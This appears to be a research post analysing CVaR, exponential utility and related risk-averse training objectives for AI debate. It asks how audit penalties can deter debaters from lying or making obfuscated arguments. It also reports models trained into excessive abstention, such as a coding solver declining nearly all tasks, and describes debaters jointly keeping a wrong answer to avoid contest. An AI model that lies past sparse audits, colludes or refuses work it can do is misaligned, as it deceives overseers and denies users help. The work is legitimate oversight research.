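CVaR lowers the penalty needed to deter lying because it leaves out what a lie gains by winning. With only two verdicts, it can't leave out that gain without also leaving out what an honest argument gains by winning.

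A fixed cap between 0 and 1 does not avoid the problem. Capping returns at 0.1 lowers the required penalty from 50 to 5.9, but it also cuts the return for a win from 1 to 0.1, while the return for a defeat stays at 0. Ordinary training with a win worth 0.1 would give the same incentives. Exponential utility keeps an incentive to win, since at β = 1 a win is worth 0.63 and a defeat 0.

### Graded scores

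If the judge scores how well each side argued, defeats can receive different scores and the tail may not be flat. This depends on how many transcripts share the lowest score. Kenton and colleagues used eight votes per debate, which allows nine possible splits. If all nine were equally common, 11% of transcripts would receive no votes, and the tail at α = 5% would still be flat. At α = 20%, the threshold would be one vote in eight, so a debater would have a reason to win one vote but not a second.

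A continuous score, such as the judge's estimated probability that a side is right, would remove the ties. Suppose honest arguments score uniformly between 0 and 1, while lies score 1 unless caught. The threshold in the batch of 512 transcripts is then about 0.05. The 25 or so defeats in the tail have a combined weight of about −0.7, and a caught lie has a weight of about −9. Batches without a caught lie also change the debater, by discouraging the honest arguments that lost most badly.

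This slightly favours lies, which never lose badly in this example. A penalty of about 1.1 is enough to outweigh the effect on average, so graded scores preserve nearly all of the saving. They also give the debater some reason to argue well, but only to avoid the worst defeats. Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.9 brings no benefit, because both are above the threshold. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), which trains systems to decide when to stop a process and collect a reward, notes that rewards above the threshold get zero weight in that setting too.

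### Adding the average back

A designer can also keep some of the ordinary objective by maximising a weighted sum of the average return and CVaR. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) gives the gradient for the average minus CVaR, which measures how far the worst outcomes fall below the average. Subtracting part of this gap from the average return gives such a weighted sum. Tamar and colleagues mention another common version, which maximises the average return while keeping CVaR above a set level. Luo and colleagues stress that these are different problems from maximising CVaR alone.

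Suppose the average and CVaR at 5% each get a weight of one half, with win-or-lose verdicts and F = 10. The average contributes 0.5 for a win, 0 for a defeat and −4.5 for a lie that won before an audit caught it. CVaR contributes nothing for wins or defeats, but it divides a caught lie's weight of −9 by α = 0.05, and halving the result gives −90. The total for a caught lie is −94.5.

Doubling all these values makes a win worth 1, a defeat 0 and a caught lie −189, without changing the direction of the gradient. Ordinary training gives the same returns when the penalty is 190, well above the 50 it needs to deter an obfuscated argument that always wins. In symmetric self-play, this equivalence holds however often the debater lies, because there are always enough defeats to keep the threshold at 0. The weighted sum restores the incentive to win, but the designer could get the same average gradient,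 with the same large weight on each caught lie, by using ordinary training with a penalty of 190.

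## Can the wasted samples be recovered?

The CVaR estimator gives zero weight to most of each batch, and researchers have found several ways to use the ignored episodes. These methods work in mazes and on simulated robots. With debaters, however, audits are scarce, and the return of an unaudited transcript doesn't show what an audit would have found. Most of the methods would therefore help a debater learn to win, but not learn that lying is penalized. The experiments below involve no debaters, and the figures for debaters come from the same simple returns as before.

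### A maze with an inspector

The Guarded Maze, where standard CVaR training got stuck in Greenberg and colleagues' experiments, closely resembles an audited debate. The short route corresponds to a lie, the guard to an auditor and the guard's fee to the penalty. The agent can't tell in advance whether the guard is there. With a guard in 20% of episodes, fees on the short route average 6.4 per trip. The agent would lose more than that by taking the extra steps of the long route, so ordinary training leads it to take the short one.

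CVaR at 5% reverses this preference. The fees follow an exponential distribution, so most are modest and a few are very large. In the worst 5% of trips on the short route, the fee is above about 44 and averages about 76, which is twelve times the average over all trips.

The maze is easier than a debate with rare audits, however. The guard appears on 20% of trips along the short route, which is four times the risk level of α = 5%, whereas a 1% audit rate is a fifth of α. Over 400 such trips the agent meets the guard about 80 times, but auditors check only about four of 400 dishonest debates. The fees in the maze also vary in size, while a debater's penalty is usually fixed.

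### Starting without risk aversion

To solve the maze, Greenberg and colleagues designed CeSoR (cross-entropy soft-risk optimization), an algorithm that combines a schedule for α with a sampler that makes dangerous conditions more common. The schedule starts α at 100%, which is ordinary training, and lowers it in a straight line to the target over the first 80% of the run, so the agent can learn from its successes early in training. After each batch, the sampler shifts the next one towards the conditions behind the worst episodes, which in the maze means more guards and higher fees. A fifth of each batch still uses the original conditions, in case the dangers change as the agent learns.

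CeSoR learned the long route only when it used both the schedule and the sampler. With the schedule alone, the agent learned the short route and kept to it. With the sampler alone, successful episodes never reached the optimizer, as in standard CVaR training.

CeSoR also did well in two other tests, both at α = 1%. In a driving game, the agent follows an erratic car that occasionally brakes hard. It reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the rare collisions that ordinary training produced. In a task where the agent rents servers to handle user requests, standard CVaR training kept eight servers running at all times. CeSoR kept five and added more when demand peaked.

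The schedule alone would probably fail for a debater as it did in the maze. With a gain of 1, a penalty of 10 and 1% audits, ordinary training rewards lying, so the early phase makes the debater less honest. As α falls, CVaR begins to favour honesty, but only for debaters that are still mostly honest. Halfway through the schedule, when α is 52.5%, the debater must be lying in fewer than 48% of its debates for this to work. If it has already learned to lie almost always, it will keep doing so even when α reaches 5%. A designer could prevent this by starting with a penalty above 100 and lowering it along with α, but the risk-averse objective was meant to avoid the need for such a large penalty.

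In symmetric self-play with win-or-lose verdicts, even a debater that habitually lies would move towards honesty once α fell below 50%. But at that point it would also lose its incentive to win, and would have to rely on whatever skill it retained from the earlier phase.

### Oversampling saves debates, not audits

The sampler assumes that the designer has some control over the training conditions, which Luo and colleagues argue is unrealistic in many settings. The assumption is realistic for audits, because the designer decides which transcripts to check. But an auditor, unlike a simulated guard, costs money.

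CeSoR uses importance weights to correct for its oversampling. Each episode's weight is the probability of its conditions in the original environment divided by their probability under the sampler. If auditors check 20% of transcripts instead of 1%, an audited transcript gets a weight of 0.05 and an unaudited one a weight of about 1.24. The average gradient is then the same as with 1% audits, but less noisy. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction α would reduce the gradient's variance to at most α times its usual value. At α = 5%, that is a reduction by at least a factor of 20.

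That saves many episodes but does not reduce the number of audits. The table uses the earlier calculation to show how many audits training needs for a debater that always lies. Returns are capped at the honest return, and importance weights restore a 1% audit rate.

| Audit rate used in training | Weight on a caught lie | Transcripts needed | Audits among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 396 | 3.96 |
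| 5% | 0.2 | 76 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 16 | 3.2 |

The weight scales the signal and the noise equally, so it cancels out. Raising the audit rate to 20% means training needs 25 times fewer transcripts, but auditors still have to check between three and four. Oversampling is worthwhile if the debates are expensive or the training run is short.

The importance weights also remove deterrence that the audits already provide. With 20% audits and a penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 2, so ordinary training would deter a lie that gains 1. The weights reduce the expected penalty to 0.1, and the designer then needs a risk-averse objective to deter the same lie. A designer who already runs 20% audits would do better to leave the weights out.

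Greenberg and colleagues credit CeSoR's sampler with keeping the agent cautious early in training, when α is still close to 100%, but exact importance weights would cancel that effect on average. The effect probably arose because they limited the weights to between 1/5 and 5, so very dangerous episodes that should have had weights below 1/5 counted too much. In the debate example, this limit would raise the weight on a caught lie from 0.05 to 0.2, as if the audit rate were 4%.

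Once the agent in the maze had learned to avoid the short route, the guard no longer affected its returns, and the sampler drifted back to the original conditions. This behavior would suit audits well, because a designer could run extra audits while lies are common and return to the basic rate as lies disappear. The designer would then have to rely on the debates that keep the original audit rate to detect any relapse.

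### Questions with known answers

An easier way to oversample is to train on questions whose answers the designer already knows. When the debater argues for a wrong answer, the designer can detect the error by comparing it with the right one, without finding the flawed step. The designer can do this for every debate, so any penalty larger than the gain from lying is enough, even under ordinary training.

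The case for this rests on argument rather than experiment, and it has two weaknesses. The comparison doesn't catch bad arguments for right answers, and the debater may learn to be honest only on the kinds of questions designers can check, while lying on open ones.

Importance weights can't correct the second problem. They adjust for how often a kind of question appears in training, but they can't show how the debater behaves on a kind that never appears. Greenberg and colleagues' proof that CeSoR converges similarly assumes that the sampler can still produce every situation the original environment can. Some training debates therefore have to be on open questions, with real audits.

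Suppose the designer copies CeSoR's split, so that 80 debates in a batch of 400 are on open questions. The debater has learned to be honest on the 320 with known answers but lies in 10% of the open ones. Each batch then contains eight lies, and auditing 1% of the open debates catches one of them every twelve or thirteen batches. Auditors need about 50 batches to examine four lies, which means checking about 40 transcripts. They would have to check the same number if every question were open. Known answers can make honesty easier to teach if it generalises to open questions, but auditors need to check as many transcripts as before to find out whether it has.

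A designer might also get more from each audit by reusing audited transcripts from earlier versions of the debater. Under the same weighting formula, a stored lie can count again, with a weight equal to its probability under the current debater divided by its probability when it was written. But these weights are unstable for long transcripts. If each of 500 tokens (words or word fragments) becomes 1% less likely, the weight falls from 1 to about 0.007. The stored lie then hardly affects training, even if the debater now tells a similar lie in different words.

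### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo and colleagues use the successful episodes that CVaR ignores. They observe that an agent often needs caution only in a few situations, as a driver does on a road that is usually empty. Their agent combines a risk-neutral policy, which can learn from every stored episode, with an adjustable one. CVaR training shapes the adjustable policy and determines how much the agent relies on it in each situation.

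They tested this at α = 10% in a smaller maze, where one square on the short route gives a very variable reward, and supplied the best risk-neutral policy in advance. The mixture learned the long route, which standard CVaR training failed to do. It relied on the adjustable policy mainly near the start, because once the agent had set off along the long route, the risk-neutral choice was to continue. In two simulated robot tasks, where the risk-neutral policy had to be learned during training, the agent using the mixture moved away from a region with noisy rewards, while the agent trained with standard CVaR stayed near its starting point.

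The method works less well when caution lowers the average return. Mead and colleagues tested it in a lunar landing game where landing on the right-hand side of the landing area earned 70 more points on average, but with a large random component. The mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy.

A debater would face this conflict throughout a debate. With a penalty of 10 and 1% audits, the risk-neutral policy is to lie, even after an honest opening statement, because the next statement offers another chance. The adjustable policy would therefore have to take over at every step. If a debate has ten statements and the mixture leaves a 1% chance of a risk-neutral lie at each, nearly 10% of transcripts contain a lie.

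### Where does Return Capping's gain come from?

Return Capping, the algorithm from Mead and colleagues that lowers high returns to a cap, trains on every episode. They present this as its main advantage over standard CVaR training, which discards all but the worst. But a simple identity shows that the two methods are closer than this suggests. If v is the threshold return, then

min(R, v) − v = R − v when R ≤ v, and 0 otherwise.

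The left-hand side is the capped return minus v, and the right-hand side is the weight that the standard estimator gives to a return R. Apart from the constant factor 1/α, the standard estimator is therefore already ordinary training on capped returns, with v as the baseline. The "discarded" episodes are those whose capped return equals the baseline. Luo and Delage write Return Capping's objective in the same form.

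Return Capping nevertheless performs much better in practice. Mead and colleagues made the Guarded Maze harder by penalizing every step, not just the first 32. All six Return Capping runs learned the long route, while none of the six standard CVaR runs reached the target. CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO to only the worst episodes, learned the long route in two of six runs. PPO is a widely used policy gradient method that limits the size of each update.

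The gain may come partly from the baseline. Return Capping replaces v with a learned prediction of the capped return. This is valid because training on capped returns is ordinary training, which allows other baselines. CVaR-PPO also uses a learned prediction but still drops the better episodes, so on average it doesn't follow the CVaR gradient. However, replacing v with another constant improves little on the standard estimator. For a debater that auditors catch in 0.1% of transcripts, using the average capped return instead of v lowers the variance of the gradient by only about 0.1%, if all transcripts have gradients of similar size. A prediction that varies with the situation could help more.

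Another possible source is more precise credit for each action. Return Capping divides the capped return into a reward for each step, equal to the change in the capped running total, and credits an action only with the rewards that follow it. In a maze, this helps identify which turn led the agent to the guard. A debater gets its verdict and any penalty at the end, so there is little reward to divide among the steps.

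The third is the minimum that Mead and colleagues set for the cap. If the worst episodes in an early batch all have the same return, a cap slightly above that return restores the difference between failure and success. The results in both mazes depended strongly on this minimum. Setting it to the threshold return of the best policy, the cap that Proposition 4.1 recommends, led the agent to the short route. A much lower minimum worked better. Mead and colleagues suggest that a low cap encourages exploration, because the agent has no reason to prefer a shorter route when both routes earn more than the cap.

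Their comparisons do not show how much each of these contributes. When verdicts are win-or-lose, only the minimum cap is likely to matter much, and it can't restore a debater's incentive to win without also restoring the gain from a successful lie.

### A network that remembers past audits

In January 2026, Luo and Delage proposed adding quantile gradients to CVaR training. A quantile is the return that a given share of episodes fall below, and CVaR at 5% is the average of all the quantiles below 5%. Their objective is a weighted sum of CVaR and this average. The two are equal, so the sum has the same value as CVaR, and only the gradient estimate changes.

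In the second part, a network learns from every step of every episode to predict the quantiles of the future return at each point. The policy gradient then favours actions that turn out better than the predicted quantile. The designer can gradually reduce the weight on this part to zero, so that training ends with ordinary CVaR training.

Luo and Delage ran each method ten times on three tasks, with only 20 episodes per update. In a maze at α = 10%, their method quickly settled on the long route, while Return Capping earned high returns but did not find the long route in every run. This comparison may understate Return Capping, because Luo and Delage gave it the best policy's threshold return, the setting that had failed in Mead and colleagues' mazes. In a lunar landing game, Luo and Delage's method was the only one that learned to land on the safe side almost every time. Whether the quantile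 updates converge from an arbitrary starting point is still an open question.

This method could help with audits in a way that the previous two could not, although this is conjecture. Its network retains information from earlier audits, so it could discourage a lie even in a batch where auditors catch none. But the network would have to recognise new lies as similar to those that auditors have caught, which may be difficult for obfuscated arguments because their flaws are hard to find.

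The network would also need enough quantiles. It predicts them at evenly spaced levels, and with 50 quantiles the lowest is at 1%. If a debater always lies and is audited 1% of the time, the penalty affects only the quantiles up to about the 1% level. The network would need more than 50 outputs to represent the penalty clearly, and more than 500 if the audit rate were 0.1%.

### Can common losses predict rare ones?

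The most ambitious repair estimates rare losses from more moderate ones. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, use a result about the far end of a distribution. For a broad class of distributions, losses beyond a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Among losses that exceed the threshold, the share that exceed it by more than x is

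(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ controls the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ controls how common very large losses are. Once an algorithm has estimated both, it can predict losses larger than any in its sample.

Their algorithm, EVAC, trains a network to predict the distribution of future losses, fits this curve to the worst 4%, and uses the fitted curve to optimise CVaR. They tested it by adding rare penalties to simulated robot tasks. In HalfCheetah, for example, a robot that exceeded a set speed had a 5% chance at each step of losing 50 points. The table shows how often the trained agents entered the region where penalties could occur, averaged over five agents per method.

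| Task | Chance of a penalty per step | EVAC | Three other risk-averse methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5% | 2.9% | 16.6–41.3% |
| Hopper | 5% | 3.7% | 11.1–56.2% |
| Walker2d | 5% | 3.0% | 14.8–20.2% |
| Navigation with one hazard | 5% | 0% | 10.9–18.3% |
| Navigation with several hazards | 3% | 2.6% | 12.9–22.3% |

EVAC avoided the penalties far more reliably than the other methods, but in Hopper and Walker2d it earned less total reward than any of them.

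The theoretical argument for EVAC is weaker than these results. Somavaji NS and colleagues compare the variance of two estimates of an extreme quantile, one from the whole distribution and one from the fitted tail. For the 99% quantile of losses and a tail that starts at the 96% quantile, their formulas imply that the tail estimate has a variance 33 times lower. But this assumes that both estimates use the same number of samples, and only 4% of real samples fall in the tail. With the same data, the variance is about 1.3 times lower. A two-parameter curve may still make better use of the tail samples, but the formulas don't measure that.

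The method may not transfer to debate, because a debate transcript receives at most one penalty, while a robot in these tasks could incur one at every step. Each penalty has a fixed size in both settings, but a HalfCheetah that ran too fast for all 1,000 steps of an episode would incur about 50 penalties, give or take seven, so its total loss could take many values.

A single fixed penalty produces no intermediate losses to extrapolate from. If a debater always lies under 1% audits and a penalty of 10, a quarter of its worst 4% of outcomes include the full penalty and the rest include none. If a sample contains no caught lies, its worst outcomes are all identical, and a curve fitted to them predicts no penalty. Ordinary defeats can't replace the missing losses, because they depend on the judge and provide no information about what an auditor would find.

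Extrapolation also estimates things the designer already knows, because the designer chooses the audit rate and the penalty. The designer doesn't know whether a particular argument is dishonest, and that can't be determined from a curve fitted to returns.

The method might be useful if auditors graded faults by severity, from a careless misquotation to an error that destroys the whole argument. Frequent minor faults could then help predict rare serious ones, but the prediction would be sensitive to the shape of the curve. Suppose the threshold is a severity of 1 and σ is 2. Of the faults above the threshold, 1.8% would have a severity of more than 9 if ξ is close to 0, compared with 6.3% if ξ is 0.25. Auditors would have to grade many faults to tell these cases apart.

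A debater in training would also adapt to the grading. It could learn to remove the minor faults but keep the one false step that an obfuscated argument needs, which would lower the extrapolated risk without changing the real risk.

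## What does it cost honest arguments that carry risk?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that only liars are penalized. But a bold argument made in good faith can also be penalized, because it contains an honest mistake or because the auditor makes one. A heavy penalty may then train debaters to avoid bold arguments even when they are honest. A designer wants a penalty that deters lying but still leaves bold, honest arguments worth making. Risk-averse objectives do not make such a penalty easier to find, and they also discourage honest arguments whose verdict is uncertain. The figures for debaters come from simplified returns, and no experiment has tested them.

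### The range of safe penalties

Suppose a bold honest argument earns h more than a safe one, and an audit would find fault with it with probability r. At audit rate p and penalty F, its average advantage over the safe argument is h − prF, so ordinary training favours it as long as F is below h/(pr). With p = 1%, r = 5% and h = 1, this limit is 2,000. A lie that gains 1 stops being worthwhile on average at a penalty of 100, so any penalty between 100 and 2,000 deters the lie but not the bold honest argument.

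Replacing p with pr in the earlier formulas gives the limits for the other objectives. A debater that is always bold has a CVaR of h − (pr/α)F. Under exponential utility, boldness raises expected utility as long as F is below ln(1 + (exp(βh) − 1)/(pr))/β.

| Objective | Lying stops paying at | Boldness stops paying at |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 100 | 2,000 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 5 | 100 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.1 | 24.4 | 53.5 |
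| Exponential utility, β = 1 | 5.15 | 8.14 |
| Exponential utility, β = 2 | 3.23 | 4.73 |

Under both the ordinary average and CVaR, the upper limit on the penalty is 20 times the lower limit, because auditors penalise a lie 20 times as often as a bold argument. CVaR lowers both limits by the same factor. A penalty of 10 under CVaR at 5% is therefore as safe for bold arguments as a penalty of 200 under ordinary training, at least when the debater is choosing between always and never being bold.

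The transformed penalties at the two ends of the range under exponential utility differ by a factor of about 20, although the range looks much narrower. If auditors check only half as many debates as planned, the range at β = 1 moves to between 5.84 and 8.84, so a penalty of 6.5 still works. Mistakes in the size of the penalty are more dangerous. If an auditor penalized a transcript 6.5 for each of two faults, the loss would be over 600 times as bad as for one fault, compared with twice as bad under ordinary training.

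Lies may also gain more than bold honest arguments. Under the ordinary average or CVaR, a safe penalty exists only if h is greater than rg, so with r = 5% and g = 1, a bold argument has to earn at least 0.05 more than a safe one. Exponential utility requires a larger margin, about 0.08 at β = 1 and 0.39 at β = 4.6, because the penalty is subtracted from whatever the argument earned. A caught lie that earned 1 therefore ends up with a higher return than a faulted honest argument that earned 0.4, and the exponential magnifies this difference. A designer could avoid the problem by giving every faulted transcript the same final return.

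### Sparing boldness takes more audits

Penalties well above the break-even point reduce the number of audits needed, but they also deter more bold arguments. At a penalty of 200, ordinary training deters bold arguments unless auditors would fault them less than 50% of the time. At 2,000, that threshold falls to 5%.

The two effects are linked exactly. Suppose an objective values a safe argument at 0, an unpenalised lie or bold argument at a, and a penalised one at −b. Boldness then pays as long as r is below

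r* = a/[p(a + b)].

Putting this into the earlier formula for the number of audits gives

audits needed = z²(1 − p)/(1 − r*)².

The table shows the result for 1% audits, z = 2, equal gains from lying and boldness, and no noise from the judge. The cap column gives the cap on returns that a designer would set if the penalty were 10.

| Bold arguments spared if r is below | Ordinary penalty | Penalty at β = 1 | Cap, with F = 10 | Dishonest transcripts to audit |
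|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 111 | 5.26 | 0.082 | 396 |
| 50% | 200 | 5.84 | 0.045 | 15.8 |
| 20% | 500 | 6.76 | 0.018 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 8.14 | 0.0045 | 4.4 |

Sparing honest arguments that auditors would fault up to 20% of the time takes about six audits instead of the minimum of four, which is a small increase. The number rises steeply only when the designer wants to spare arguments that auditors would fault almost as often as lies. Since the formula holds for any objective that scores each transcript by its return, exponential utility and fixed caps can't improve on an ordinary penalty of the right size. To spare riskier honest arguments with the same number of audits, the designer has to make the audits more accurate.

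### What should count as a fault?

The designer can also change r by changing what auditors penalise. The economics of law enforcement offers two rules. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause. Polinsky and Shavell show that if enforcement is certain, the best fine equals the harm, because people then commit a harmful act only when their gain exceeds the harm. A higher fine would over-deter by preventing acts whose gain exceeds the harm. A fault-based rule, which fines only people whose conduct falls short of a standard, avoids this problem but requires the state to know more about each case.

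Auditors can penalise every flaw they find, which is strict liability, or only dishonesty, which is a fault-based rule. Suppose that auditors find fault with 5% of the bold arguments they check, 4% because the debater made an honest mistake and 1% because the auditor did. If auditors excuse the debaters' honest mistakes, r falls from 5% to 1%, and the upper limit under ordinary training rises from 2,000 to 10,000. But auditors may also excuse some lies, especially obfuscated ones, where even the debater may be unable to locate the flaw. If half of all lies pass as honest mistakes, the lower limit rises from 100 to 200. The safe range is still wider than under strict liability, because the upper limit is now 50 times the lower one instead of 20 times.

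Wrongful punishment is a standard objection to Becker's case for rare, severe penalties. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, list it among the reasons the policy may fail, since large fines on innocent people could do society great harm. They also prove that Becker's conclusion still holds if offenders have rank-dependent preferences, which weight outcomes by their rank, as CVaR does. But in their model only people who commit the offence risk a fine, so the proof doesn't address wrongful punishment.

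Agarwal and colleagues include such mistakes in their model of a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to send an answer for review. Let t be the probability that a review faults a wrong answer and f the probability that it faults a right one. The solver can also err, so that with probability ε an honest attempt comes out wrong or a dishonest one comes out right. In the notation used here, ordinary training deters misconduct when

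pF(1 − 2ε)(t − f) > g.

With t = 90%, f = 10% and ε = 10%, the penalty has to exceed 156 instead of 100. Errors therefore raise the penalty needed to keep solvers honest, and also make that penalty more dangerous to honest solvers.

Targeted audits can make this worse. In one protocol that Agarwal and colleagues propose, every answer the auditor flags as suspicious is reviewed, along with a random sample of the rest. They warn that deterrence can fail if the auditor flags right answers more often than wrong ones. In debate, bold honest arguments may look suspicious. If auditors checked 5% of these arguments but only 1% of lies, the upper limit on the penalty would fall from 2,000 to 400.

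### CVaR can trap a cautious debater

The CVaR range of 5 to 100 compares a debater that is always bold with one that is always safe, but training has to move from one to the other in small steps. Take a penalty of 10, well inside the range. Always being bold has a CVaR of 0.9, compared with 0 for always being safe. If the debater is bold in a share q of its debates and safe in the rest, its CVaR is

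−q·pr(F − h)/α

for any q up to about 95%. This is negative whenever F exceeds h, however small r is. A debater that starts out safe therefore moves away from boldness, even if auditors would fault only one bold argument in a million.

The cause is the same as in the trap for habitual liars. Successful bold arguments fall outside the worst 5% of outcomes, so training doesn't reward them until the debater argues boldly in more than 95% of its debates.

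But this pressure is weak. At F = 10, CVaR discourages boldness only one-twentieth as strongly as it discourages lying. If a debater is bold in 10% of its arguments, only about one in 39 batches of 512 transcripts contains a faulted transcript. Keeping some of the ordinary average in the objective could reverse the pressure. In this example, a weight between 8% and 67% on the average favours boldness and still deters lying. But as before, an equal mixture gives a mostly safe debater the same incentives as ordinary training with a penalty of 190.

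A cap fixed at the safe honest return removes the reward for boldness. The cap was introduced to stop a habitual liar from staying dishonest, but if F exceeds h, it also discourages boldness from every starting point. A cap of 0.05 would not discourage the bold arguments in this example, but the designer would have to set it precisely, since it has to lie between 0.0045 and 0.091.

### Models that stop trying

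Language models have become too cautious even under ordinary training. Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver either wrote a program or abstained. The auditor could then write a test to expose a bug, or abstain. During training, a controller switched between eight sets of rewards, some of which gave the solver a larger reward for abstaining or a larger penalty for errors that the auditor caught.

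A wrong program counted as a hallucination. With the controller, hallucinations fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all samples over 80 rounds. The best of the three main baselines ended at 59.8%, and the reported 52% reduction is relative to that figure. Each method had only one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Some of the improvement came from abstaining more often. When forced to answer every task, the trained solver failed on 86% of the tasks where it would have abstained, compared with 58% of all tasks. Its abstentions were therefore well chosen on the whole, but it would have solved about one in seven of the tasks it declined. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it produced far fewer wrong programs than a baseline with simple fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer problems overall.

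The solver became much more cautious in a variant that trained it alone and rewarded it with 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong program. It abstained on 97.5% of validation tasks and solved 1.5%. On LiveCodeBench it abstained on all 400 tasks. Errors carried no penalty, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of success exceeded 10%. The solver trained with the controller got 42% of tasks right when forced to answer them all, so abstaining on nearly every task probably gave up a lot of reward. Training only the solver did not cause this by itself, since the solver-only baseline, which had no reward for abstaining, still hallucinated on 62.2% of samples.

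Penalties for errors can produce a similar collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A rational model would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5. The paper proves that training can instead make the model refuse nearly every question. This happens if answering every question would give a negative average reward and the decision to answer depends on one bounded internal signal shared across questions. The losses on hard questions then make the model less likely to answer easy ones too.

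As the model answers less often, there is less evidence that some answers are rewarded. Training usually includes a penalty for straying from the original model, but its pull back towards that model weakens at the same rate. The average reward rises towards zero, so the run appears to be improving. Che and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that within ten updates it stopped answering questions it could still solve.

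If the result proved for answers also holds for bold arguments, penalties on hard questions could teach a debater to be timid on easy ones too. This extension is a conjecture, and the proof covers only certain kinds of models. If it is right, sparing bold arguments on the questions where they work best may not be enough to prevent timidity, and they would still have to earn a net reward on average across all the training questions.

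Dividing advantages by the group's spread causes the opposite problem. Che and colleagues show that if a group contains only one answer, its advantage has the same size whether the answer earns 1 or loses λ, so the rule acts as if λ were 1, whatever value the designer chose. In a group of eight debate transcripts with one bold argument or one lie, the advantage would be +2.65 without a penalty and −2.65 with one. At a 1% audit rate, training would reinforce both bold arguments and lies.

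Their remedy is to make the model answer every question and state its confidence, then score that confidence for accuracy. Users can then ignore answers below a chosen confidence. A debater could similarly state how sure it is of each step, so that an honest mistake in a step marked doubtful would bring only a small penalty. Nobody has tried this with audited debates. A liar could also mark its false step as doubtful, though a judge might then give the argument less weight.

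### The cost of an uncertain verdict

A larger penalty affects only arguments that auditors may fault, but a risk-averse objective also affects arguments they would never fault, because the judge's verdict is uncertain too. Suppose an honest debater can choose between two arguments that no auditor would fault. The cautious one always gets half the votes, while the strong one gets all of them 70% of the time and none 30% of the time. The strong argument averages 0.7, so ordinary training favours it however large the penalty is. CVaR at 5% averages only the worst 5% of outcomes, which are all defeats for the strong argument, so it scores that argument 0 and favours the cautious one.

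The table shows how often the strong argument would have to win before each objective preferred it.

| Objective | Win rate needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 50% |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.14 | 52% |
| Exponential utility, β = 1 | 62% |
| Exponential utility, β = 2 | 73% |
| Exponential utility, β = 4.6 | 91% |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 97.5% |

A mild exponential objective with a β of 0.14 is enough to deter lying when the penalty is 20, and it raises the win rate that a risky honest argument needs by only two percentage points. With a penalty of 2, deterring lying would take a β of 4.6, and that much risk aversion rules out most strong arguments.

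This also weakens an assumption in Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate. They expect the judge's random errors to "wash out over the course of training", leaving only systematic errors as a concern. Random errors cancel in an average, but they lower the CVaR and the exponential utility of any argument they affect. If judges are less consistent about difficult honest arguments than about simple ones, a risk-averse debater will learn to avoid the difficult ones even if judges are right about them on average.

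Asking the judge several times would help. If the strong argument gets eight independent votes, each with a 70% chance of favoring it, its CVaR at 5% rises from 0 to 0.34. That is still below the cautious argument's 0.5, and reversing the preference would take roughly two dozen votes. But repeated votes don't remove uncertainty that they share. If the outcome depends on which counterargument the opponent finds, all the votes may go the same way.

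### Applying CVaR to the penalties alone

A designer could keep uncertain verdicts from counting against honest arguments by splitting the return into verdicts and penalties. Training would then maximise the average verdict and apply CVaR only to the penalties.

This amounts to setting a larger penalty. Suppose auditors penalise a fraction x of transcripts, and x is no greater than α. The worst fraction α of penalties includes all of these, together with transcripts that have no penalty, so its average is xF/α. The objective is therefore

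average verdict − x(F/α),

which is exactly what ordinary training maximises with a penalty of F/α. At α = 5%, a penalty of 10 becomes one of 200.

The equivalence also holds for the estimated gradient. In a batch of 512 transcripts, the worst 5% covers 26. As long as auditors penalise 25 or fewer, the standard CVaR estimator gives each penalised transcript the same weight as ordinary training with a penalty of 200. The two methods therefore need the same number of audits and produce equally noisy updates. The equivalence still holds if penalties are graded by severity, because all of them fall within the worst 5% and CVaR multiplies each by the same factor.

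The methods differ only when penalties are more common than α. As before, CVaR can then give a debater that lies often no incentive to lie slightly less. With an ordinary penalty of 200, every lie the debater gives up lowers its average penalty.

Applying the exponential only to the penalties likewise amounts to setting larger penalties. If the penalties are graded, it would also change their proportions, penalizing serious faults far more heavily than minor ones.

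### Two risk-averse debaters

When two debaters divide the judge's votes, their returns always add up to 1. Their average returns do too, so anything that raises one debater's average lowers the other's by the same amount. The game is zero-sum apart from this constant. An audit penalty lowers one debater's return without raising the other's, but a designer can keep the sum constant by adding the amount deducted to the opponent's return.

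No such payment makes the debate zero-sum again under CVaR. At α = 5%, each debater has a CVaR of 0 if the debate is a coin flip in which the winner takes all the votes, but 0.5 if both are certain to get half the votes. The two debaters therefore share an interest in a predictable verdict, and both can gain by avoiding a contest.

Debate relies on each side wanting to expose the other's errors. Suppose a critic notices a dubious claim. It can let the claim pass and be sure of 40% of the votes, or challenge it for a 60% chance of winning all of them. Ordinary training favours the challenge, but CVaR at 5% favours silence. Exponential utility favours the challenge at β = 1 and silence at β = 2.

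The same preference can sustain a dishonest outcome. Suppose the rules let both debaters defend the same popular but wrong answer and split the votes evenly, while a debater who switches to the right answer wins 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, switching raises the debater's expected score from 0.5 to 0.7, so agreeing on the wrong answer is not an equilibrium. Under CVaR at 5%, switching lowers the debater's score from 0.5 to 0, so the agreement is stable. It is also stable under exponential utility at β = 2, but not at β = 1.

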